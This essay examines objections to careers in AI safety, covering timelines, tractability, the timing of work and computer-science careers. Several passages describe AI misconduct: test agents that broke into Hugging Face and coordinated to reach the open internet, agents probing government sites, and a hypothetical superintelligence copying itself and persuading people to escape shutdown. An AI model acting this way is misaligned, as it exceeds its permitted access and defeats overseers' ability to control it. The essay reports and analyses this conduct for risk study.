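# Is it worth working on AI safety and global catastrophic risk? The objections about timing, tractability and computer science careers

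## What the three objections say and what they are aimed at

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do serious damage to human welfare worldwide, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Over the past two decades, research institutes and charities have formed to work on such risks. They now give much of their attention to artificial intelligence (AI), because people might lose control of very capable systems or use them to do enormous harm. Some people who work on these risks encourage others to join them. Those who consider it, including computer science students, often encounter three objections. The first is that it is too early to do useful work on the dangers of advanced AI. The second is that any one person's work has a negligible chance of mattering. The third is that a computer science graduate should not assume that research is the best way to help.

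### The claim under attack

The objections are replies to a claim about careers. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, looks for large, neglected problems that more work could help solve. It has ranked advanced AI and catastrophic pandemics as top problems since 2016.

80,000 Hours makes its current case for working on AI risks in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by Zershaaneh Qureshi (February 2026). Qureshi argues that AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields, perhaps within the next decade. That could transform society as thoroughly as farming and the steam engine did, and much faster, especially if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. Such rapid change would bring several dangers at once, including AI systems with their own goals that humans cannot control, small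 groups that use AI to seize power, easier access to biological weapons, and war between great powers. People can do something about these dangers, but only a few thousand are trying, so working on them may be a reader's best opportunity to do good.

Qureshi recommends AI risk to people who can find a role that really suits them, and does not want every reader to drop their present work. An earlier 80,000 Hours article, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, similarly limited its recommendation to people "well-placed to contribute". So showing that most people should not work on AI safety does not refute anything 80,000 Hours claims.

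Behind the claim stands a framework with three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in work would solve. Neglectedness is how little work the problem already receives, counted in people or money. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors so that they multiply (it calls tractability "solvability"). In words, the product is roughly:

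good done by one extra person = good done by solving the whole problem × share of the problem that doubling the work would solve × share of a doubling that one person supplies

As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a thousand people are working to prevent it, and doubling that number would remove one hundredth of the risk. One extra person is a thousandth of that doubling, so that person lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10% × 1/100 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Whether that is a lot depends on how much is at stake, and people disagree sharply about how to weigh that against such a small probability.

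80,000 Hours does not treat such products as measurements. It scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, adds the scores, and is reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when the totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, which it does not believe. It also keeps personal fit, meaning how well a person is likely to do in a role compared with others who might take it, outside the three factors. This matters because the organisation thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

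### The terms of the dispute

The US Congress defined global catastrophic risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). A pandemic that killed several hundred million people would be an example. The Act also required the government to assess such risks over the next 30 years, and Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote that assessment at RAND, an American research institute.

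Existential risk is narrower. Congress used the term for human extinction alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced it in 2002, also counted any outcome that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. People who work on the subject usually use Bostrom's wider sense. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

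The gap between the two kinds of risk can be very large. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if you count only people now alive, but worse by a margin that is hard to quantify if you also count all the generations that would have followed. Much of the case for this work depends on counting those future generations, though a person can also worry about AI or pandemics simply because they could kill people alive today.

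The other terms describe the work and ways of valuing it:

- Technical safety research is research on making AI systems behave as intended, and on finding out whether they do. One technique among those that 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists is to plant fake credentials where an AI system works, so that any attempt to use them sets off an alarm.
- AI governance is work on the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. A law that protects employees who report dangers inside AI companies is an example.
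- Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure a 10% chance of solving a whole problem is worth as much as a certainty of solving a tenth of it.
- Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of work, given all the work that others do. The twentieth engineer on a team may add much less than the second did.
- Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. If someone turns down a job and the runner-up would do it nearly as well, the impact of taking it is only the gap between the two.

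### The objections as arguments

The timing objection concerns AI:

1. People can do useful work on a danger only once they know roughly what form it will take.
2. The AI systems that could cause a catastrophe do not exist yet, and nobody knows how they will work.
3. There will be enough time to do the work when those systems are closer.
4. So people should leave the work for later and put their effort into something else now.

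The third premise, that there will be time later, is easy to overlook, but the argument fails without it. If there will not be time, ignorance about future systems is a reason to start learning about them.

The negligible-chance objection applies to any large risk:

1. One person's work will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens.
2. When the chance of making a difference is that small, the size of the stakes cannot make up for it.
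3. So a person who wants to do good should choose work with better odds.

The premises here are of different kinds. The first is an estimate about the world. Some people accept it because they think the problem is too hard for anyone to solve, and others because they think it is so easy that companies will solve it without help. The *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a catalogue on a personal wiki, includes the combined argument that extra effort is superfluous if the optimists are right and futile if the pessimists are right. The premise about stakes is a principle for making decisions. Bostrom (2013) opposes it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, arguing that on many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. An advocate of the work needs to refute only one of these premises.

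The career objection has a more modest conclusion:

1. People do most good in work that suits them and that would otherwise go undone or go worse.
2. A computer science degree does not show that its holder would be good at research, or that more research is what the field most lacks.
3. So a computer science graduate should not assume that research is the best way to help.

A person can accept all of that and still spend their career on AI risk. 80,000 Hours lists policy, information security, AI hardware, operations, journalism and well-paid work that funds donations as ways to contribute. So the career objection is more a correction to a common assumption among people with technical training than a dispute with 80,000 Hours.

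Each objection can hold while the others fail. If dangerous AI is forty years away and will rest on methods nobody has invented, research today might be wasted, even if a small team of computer scientists could solve the problem in the thirty-fifth year. If dangerous systems are two years away and only research helps, it is not too early to start, and research is the right job for a computer scientist who wants to help. But if ten thousand able people are already doing that research, one more adds almost nothing. Only the career objection holds if the danger is close and each newcomer makes a real difference, but the laboratories already have all the researchers they can use and cannot find people to secure their systems against theft.

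### How they differ from denying the risk

None of the three objections is that the risk is unreal, and people who raise them can think the danger is grave. Someone who gives up on safety work because catastrophe looks certain is more alarmed than the people who continue it. Some prominent scientists do come close to saying the risk is unreal. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called worries about extinction "preposterous".

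The two positions are easy to confuse because they can produce the same number. The chance that someone's work prevents a catastrophe is the chance that the catastrophe would otherwise happen, multiplied by the chance that the work would then stop it. A person who puts the danger at 10% and the effect of the work at one in 100,000 gets one in a million, and so does a person who swaps the two figures. But someone who doubts the danger should look at what AI systems can do, while someone who doubts the work should look at what safety research has achieved. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks* records an objection that combines both doubts, which is that the risks are too unlikely and too poorly understood for the work to be cost-effective. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good.) Anyone who makes that objection should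 say how much of the doubt is about the danger and how much is about the work.

### Everyone, or this person now

On LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI, a post titled *Best arguments against worrying about AI risk?* separated reasons not to worry from reasons not to enter the field. Even if AI is the greatest danger and biological risk comes second, someone with a strong interest in biology may do better to work on biological risk. Each of the three objections can be divided in a similar way, into a claim about everybody and a claim about one person at one time.

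| Objection | About everyone | About one person now |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Nobody can do useful safety work yet. | Others can, but this student should train first. |
| Negligible chance | The whole field will not change the outcome. | The field may change it, but one more member adds next to nothing. |
| Career | The field needs other skills more than research. | The field needs researchers, but this graduate would not be a good one. |

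It matters which of these a critic means. If nobody can do useful work yet, then neither can this student, but one student's inability to contribute doesn't show that nobody can. The last person to join a field may add very little even though the field as a whole achieves a great deal, because earlier arrivals took the best opportunities. The *List of arguments against working on AI safety* gives the crowded-field argument in this form, saying that there is enough momentum already, so "I personally don't need to enter the field". One reply on LessWrong set out a harsher version, which its author did not endorse. On that view the extra person does harm, because useful work might take special talent or judgement, and a mass of unsuitable newcomers could drown out the people who have it.

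The claim about one person matters mostly to someone choosing a job, while a foundation deciding what to fund mostly needs the claim about everyone. 80,000 Hours similarly says that a large group of people who coordinate should probably spread out over several problems. Each member should look for a comparative advantage, which is the work where they give up least compared with the others who could do it.

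### Who raises them, and about which risks

The timing objection comes mainly from people who study AI and expect slow progress. Qureshi cites an influential argument by the researcher Ege Erdil that AI able to compete with humans at most cognitive tasks is several decades away, though a long forecast alone does not show that work should wait. Philosophers have the most to say about whether enormous stakes can outweigh a tiny probability. Critics within effective altruism tend to compare this work with other causes. The wiki's author, for example, finds nearly every argument on the list weak except opportunity cost, the objection that another problem may deserve the effort more. The career objection mainly concerns students and people thinking of changing jobs, who have to decide whether to apply for a research post or a different one.

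A critic can raise the negligible-chance and career objections against work on any catastrophic risk, but the timing objection has little force against work on nuclear war or pandemics. Nuclear weapons exist, and humanity has come close to using them by mistake. COVID-19 most likely killed over 20 million people, according to 80,000 Hours, whose guide also describes defences that do not depend on knowing which disease comes next, such as regularly sequencing waste water to catch new pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and sterilising the air in buildings with ultraviolet lamps. The gravest fears about AI concern systems more capable than any that exist, so it makes sense to ask whether work on them can wait. But the timing objection does not apply to all work on AI risk. As Qureshi notes, an AI system that was good only at biotechnology could help someone design a dangerous pathogen,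 and people can work against that danger without knowing how a more general system would behave.

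## The argument that it is too early to act

People who think it is too early to work on the dangers of advanced AI often argue by comparison. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. In 2024 Yann LeCun argued that nobody could have made a jet airliner safe in 1925 because nobody had yet invented the turbojet. Engineers later made jets safe by improving their designs over decades, and he expects AI to become safe in the same way. He also still thinks that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence.

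The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a longer case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also predict, as 80,000 Hours notes, that future AI systems will be tools under human control rather than agents with goals of their own. If they are right, people will have a long time to discover problems with AI, and most of those problems will look familiar.

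These views give the timing objection a fuller form, with four premises:

1. AI systems that could cause a catastrophe are far off.
2. Before such systems arrive, people will get clear warning and have time to step in.
3. Work done now will not fit the systems that matter.
4. AI already does harm, and that harm has a better claim on the effort.

On this argument, work on the dangers of advanced AI should wait. Ng's comparison depends almost entirely on advanced AI being far off. LeCun's could hold even if timelines (estimates of when very capable AI will arrive) were much shorter, because the engineers who made jets safe needed an aircraft to test and accidents small enough to learn from, not decades of notice. Someone who concedes that advanced AI could arrive soon can therefore still argue that there will be enough warning to make it safe.

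### Are dangerous systems far off?

Ten years ago most AI researchers thought human-level AI was decades away. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert in its poll gave a 50% chance of it arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Forecasts did not get any closer for several years after that. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50% chance by 2060, while researchers who had also answered in 2016 had moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

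Since 2022, AI researchers have quickly brought forward their forecasts of when machines will outperform humans. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly asks people who publish at leading AI venues when there will be an even chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the answer as 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey. The answer was 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect later developments.

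The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts from the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. An expert who gave exactly those answers would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 80% × 25%, or 20%.

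The AI Futures Project, a group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. In August, the one who expected it soonest had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

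These forecasters are not all predicting the same thing:

| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans | Even odds by 2042 (Portfolio) |
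| AGI | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2098 (Portfolio) |

Much of the recent change comes from measurements of what AI systems can do. 80,000 Hours points out that in mid-2023 the best systems did only slightly better than random guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and that many have outperformed human experts since early 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey on 20 April 2026, the best system could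 complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert predicted that this would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The AI Futures Project has explained how such results changed its forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. Daniel Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an AI must manage before it can replace a company's programmers, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. That second change was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and other people could reasonably judge differently. The group has also revised its dates in the other direction, with its *AI Futures Model* (2025)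 putting full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had.

The November revision rests largely on one report. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks, and they estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. They would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

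Informed people's forecasts still differ by decades, partly because of how the question is worded. AI Impacts got dates 56 years apart when it asked about every task in one case and every occupation in the other, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. AI Impacts' results may err in the other direction, because researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to and are probably under-represented.

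People also disagree about what will happen once AI systems can do AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Most expected AI agents to turn gradually from assistants into autonomous developers of AI, but they disagreed about what would follow. If each generation of AI builds a better one much faster, the remaining progress may take months. Someone who accepts every measurement so far could still expect it to take decades if progress depends on slow experiments or scarce chips.

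People also disagree about whether the tests resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data released by OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Real research tasks are messier than test tasks, and he found that AI could handle only much shorter ones. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His case uses little if any data from Anthropic, the company where METR reported the acceleration. Anthropic has not released comparable figures, so the two sides are arguing partly about evidence that only Anthropic can see.

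The timing objection requires confidence that dangerous AI is far away. This evidence makes such confidence hard to justify, though it doesn't show that dangerous AI is close. 80,000 Hours thinks that even a 10% chance of rapid transformation within a decade would be enough reason to prepare, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning around a broad spread of dates. Preparation can also be slow. 80,000 Hours notes that about 50 years passed between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris climate agreement. 2050 is only 24 years away, so someone could accept the panel's median date and still think that some of the work, such as international agreements, should start now.

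### Will there be warning, and time to use it?

A group of philosophers reconstructed the second premise from what sceptics have said in the press. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. In outline it runs:

1. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far better than humans at almost everything, could threaten humanity only after events had passed several checkpoints.
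2. These include building the system at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and leaving it running once it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to step in.

On this view, people can prevent the catastrophe if they make the right decisions along the way. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity for as long as it relied on people for energy and computer chips. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers.

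Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This conclusion follows fairly directly from defining superintelligence as vastly better than humans at planning and persuasion, so it will not persuade a sceptic who expects AI to remain bad at some of those things.

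They think the decision whether to build the system is a more promising checkpoint, but it works only if people can tell that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to avoid building it. Developers understand little about how their systems work, and new abilities have surprised them before. The authors also doubt that people would cooperate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading company joined.

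Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who works on AI risk himself, makes a more careful case for expecting warning. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he argued that AI will probably improve gradually and spread through the economy as it does. If AI systems have some deep fault, such as a tendency to deceive their designers, people should see mild versions of it first, in systems that can't do much damage. People would also be more likely to do useful work in advance. Garfinkel didn't think this settled the matter, because people saw climate change coming and have not dealt with it adequately.

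Events in 2026 came close to testing both views. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, and that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

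This was a warning of the kind Garfinkel predicted. AI systems did something serious that nobody had asked for, nobody died, and the public knew a good deal about it within weeks. But the answer to Schmidt's question is now less comforting. The victim noticed the attack before the developer did, and the developer needed about a week to trace the attack to its own test. That was soon enough in this case, but it might not be if the agents were more capable and were trying to avoid discovery.

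The companies also showed some willingness to stop. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, this time after its agents had probed US government websites. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his staff he was open to slowing down, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for a slowdown.

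Swoboda and colleagues predicted that companies unable to agree on a pause in 2023 would not act responsibly when more was at stake. The pauses of 2026 are at least slight evidence against that prediction. But each company paused after something had gone wrong, and decided for itself what to stop and for how long. OpenAI began releasing a new model, Astra, six days after its largest training run resumed. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its old pace, so Anthropic had not slowed down overall despite its pause.

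*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. But researchers can't impose either. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* argues that the companies will not be able to slow down until their governments want them to, because the United States and China each want to win. A warning could therefore change very little even if it persuaded nearly everyone who works on AI.

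Future warnings may also be harder for outsiders to see. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at programming or AI research for their own use. Inspectors such as METR have access only when a company allows it. 80,000 Hours is also concerned that if people get used to AI systems misbehaving without disaster, they may ignore the signs, and a more capable system may then behave much worse without further warning.

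Even if the warnings are clear and the companies heed them, waiting works only if people can do the necessary work between the warning and the danger. A two-week pause is long enough to apply existing safety methods, but probably not to invent new ones. Anyone who waits for warnings is therefore relying partly on people who started earlier. METR, for example, could help investigate the Hugging Face attack within weeks because it had been testing AI systems since at least early 2023, when it worked under another name.

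### Will today's work fit the systems that matter?

LeCun's jet comparison is mainly about this premise. If someone builds dangerous AI with methods nobody has thought of yet, people who study today's systems may be solving the wrong problems. Toby Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing what a distant risk will require.

The field's history gives the premise some support. Garfinkel noted in 2020 that the classic arguments for AI risk relied on the difficulty of stating human preferences precisely enough for a machine to follow. But systems had already learned from data how to recognise faces and fly helicopters, skills that nobody had specified precisely either. He asked why human preferences should be different. A researcher who had spent the previous ten years trying to write preferences down might have been working on a problem that machine learning had changed.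 Garfinkel still wanted the field to grow, partly because so few people were in it.

80,000 Hours accepts that the first dangerous systems may not use current methods and that some current research may turn out to be useless. It gives three reasons for doing the work anyway.

Critics have underestimated current methods before. In 2022 LeCun said that systems trained on text would never be able to explain what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. OpenAI's GPT-4, released the following year, could explain it easily. This is a good reason to distrust claims about what current methods will never do, but it is weaker evidence that those methods will lead to dangerous AI. They could succeed at many things that critics thought impossible and still not produce it.

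Powerful systems may also arrive soon, possibly before 2030, in which case they will probably share some important features with today's. Even if most current techniques become obsolete, a community of researchers will be ready to work on whatever replaces them. The argument about shared features depends on short timelines, so it won't persuade someone who expects AGI in 2050. The argument about a community can still hold if AGI takes longer, but only if researchers trained on one kind of system can adapt to another. LeCun could reply that studying propellers in 1925 would not have given people much of an advantage with jets.

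Finally, some of the work does not depend on how the systems are built. A government can require developers to show evidence that a system is safe before they release it, without knowing which methods they will use. This seems the strongest of the three replies, because it holds even if LeCun is right about large language models and the panel is right about 2050. But it is a much stronger argument for policy work than for the technical research a computer science student probably has in mind.

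LeCun's comparison also has a weakness. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because each one killed only the people involved, but humanity might not recover from the first serious failure of an advanced AI system, in which case no one could use the lessons to build a safer one. So the comparison again depends on whether smaller AI failures will come first and give warning.

### Do present harms have a better claim?

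AI systems already spread false information, treat people unfairly because of biases in their training data, and erode privacy. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru think that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. Swoboda and colleagues set this out as the Distraction Argument. Its first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
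- Technology executives come to dominate policy debates, where they argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies get to frame public debate around future risks.
- Political leaders write laws about AI systems that may exist one day.

The other premise is that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The paper examines whether each effect happens, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would lead to distraction. Funding for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than discussion of existential risk. Executives are prominent in debates about most industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually downplayed the risks. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills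 on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They also cite Erich Grunewald, who found in 2023 that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on present harms had held steady or grown while concern about extinction rose. They conclude that the Distraction Argument lacks empirical support, but allow that some trade-offs exist. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that does nothing to reduce the larger risk.

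This is a reasonable answer to a claim about public debate up to 2024, though one author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a side in the dispute. It can't show what happened to public attention after the Hugging Face attack, when fear of AI catastrophe became a much bigger news story. It also doesn't answer the fourth premise as it applies to one person. Public attention can grow to cover both kinds of harm, but a researcher who spends a year studying deception in AI systems can't spend the same year on biased hiring software. To choose, the researcher has to compare how much good each would do, and the Distraction Argument doesn't help with that comparison.

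The line between present and future harms is also less clear than the argument suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025. The five harms they rated most severe for the next five years included false information, which is already a problem, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. Their threshold for a catastrophe was low for this subject, since $100 billion in losses would qualify even if no one died. But someone who cares only about the next five years could still find plenty of risks on that list to work on.

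In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about something close to the timing objection. It summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of the alignment problem, which is that an advanced AI system may give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a majority called this a very important problem (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%), and a majority thought it harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

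A researcher who thinks alignment is exactly as valuable as other AI research would have given the same answer, so it doesn't show that respondents wanted to leave the problem alone. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 70% of respondents in the same survey wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. They may have meant safety research more broadly than Russell's problem, or have thought that other people should do it. At the time, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047. By the end of the following year, AI Impacts' respondents had moved that date five years earlier.

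## How the value of safety work depends on when it is done

Even if it is not too early for some work on AI risk, people still have to choose which work to do first. Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives one reason to leave work until a danger is close and four reasons to start early, and argues that these reasons favour different kinds of work.

### A reason to wait and four reasons to start

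The reason to wait is nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will help against a distant danger. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem without her, or that rules on AI research would have mattered more than the research itself. She could not have known this at the start, but she would have found out by waiting. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the closer to the danger it is done.

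Other things are not equal, and four effects favour an early start:

- Course setting means checking whether the effort is going in the right direction. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs people who can switch between risks, it wastes less the sooner somebody notices.
- Self-improvement means lasting gains in what a person or an organisation can do. A degree is worth more at the beginning of a career because there are more years in which to use it.
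- Growth means using work now to obtain more work later. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred extra hours, because recruits bring in others until the movement has reached most of the people who are likely to join.
- Serial depth means that some work consists of steps that people must take in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Hiring a thousand researchers in the final year may not make up for steps that nobody took earlier.

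Ord was least sure about serial depth, the need to do some research in sequence. It would be foolish to save all the research for the last year, but the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years before the results are needed. A movement that grows too quickly may also lose its values or collapse.

He guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. So he wanted people to start by recruiting, working out priorities, and building up resources useful against any risk, such as money and political influence, and to leave most direct research for later. He made an exception for early research that serves those aims, for instance by showing whether a risk is credible or by winning the respect of academics.

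Ord did not calculate either figure, and he was thinking of a danger 25 to 35 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes this century. Anyone who trusts that forecast has about as much time as Ord had in mind and could follow much of his advice unchanged, but a plan that starts with a degree would take too long for someone who expects AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

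### Why each extra researcher adds less

Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt asked how not knowing the date affects this advice. The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra work falls as more people join, so he first worked that out for problems of unknown difficulty.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that people will solve a problem once they have put in a certain amount of work, and not before. For something like writing down a concrete description of human values, they may not know the amount even to the nearest power of ten. His rough test for such ignorance is that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. The simplest way to represent it is to pick a lowest plausible difficulty a and a highest b, and to treat every tenfold step between them as equally likely. After x units of work:

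chance of having solved the problem = log(x/a) ÷ log(b/a)

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 years of one researcher's time. That range has four tenfold steps, and if they are equally likely, each has a 25% chance of containing the amount of work needed. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 takes 900 more and adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. The next 25 points take another 9,000. Each doubling of the total within this range adds about 7.5 points, a pattern called logarithmic returns.

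The value of one more researcher-year is the slope of that curve, 1 ÷ (x × ln(b/a)), where ln is the natural logarithm, so it falls in proportion to 1/x. In the example, it is about 1 in 9,200 when the field has done 1,000 researcher-years of work and 1 in 92,000 when it has done 10,000. If the first 1,000 researcher-years have failed, people can rule out the easier possibilities, which raises the next one's chance of success to about 1 in 6,900. Even then, the value falls almost in proportion to 1/x.

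The approximation is poor when people know something about the difficulty. A problem may include a long routine task that nobody can skip, so early work has no chance of solving the problem. Or there may be a slow method that is sure to succeed eventually, so the chance of success jumps when enough work has been done to complete it.

Whole fields of research seem to follow a similar pattern. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has risen roughly in a straight line while the resources spent on finding them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. He also cites a study in which young fields did better. Their output, measured by the number of first-rate contributors, grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, so quadrupling the total doubled the output. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. *Better than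 logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which some lines of inquiry are far more promising than others and researchers can tell which. They pursue the best ones first, and all the later work adds only a limited amount.

### When nobody knows the date

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses logarithmic returns to compare two problems. In S ("soon"), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, and in L ("later"), it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Almost everybody at the time thought L was more likely. But if AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's work will matter more.

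His first model covers direct work, such as research on how to make AI systems safe:

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

- v is the value of a little extra work on a problem, measured by its chance of averting an existential catastrophe.
- p is the probability that people will face that problem.
- n is how relevant work done today will prove to be, which allows for nearsightedness.
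- r is all the useful work that people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution.

The last ratio is inverted because marginal value falls as 1/r. If a problem will receive ten times as much work in total, an extra unit of work on it is worth a tenth as much.

The median estimates from researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra direct work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival was judged less than a quarter as likely.

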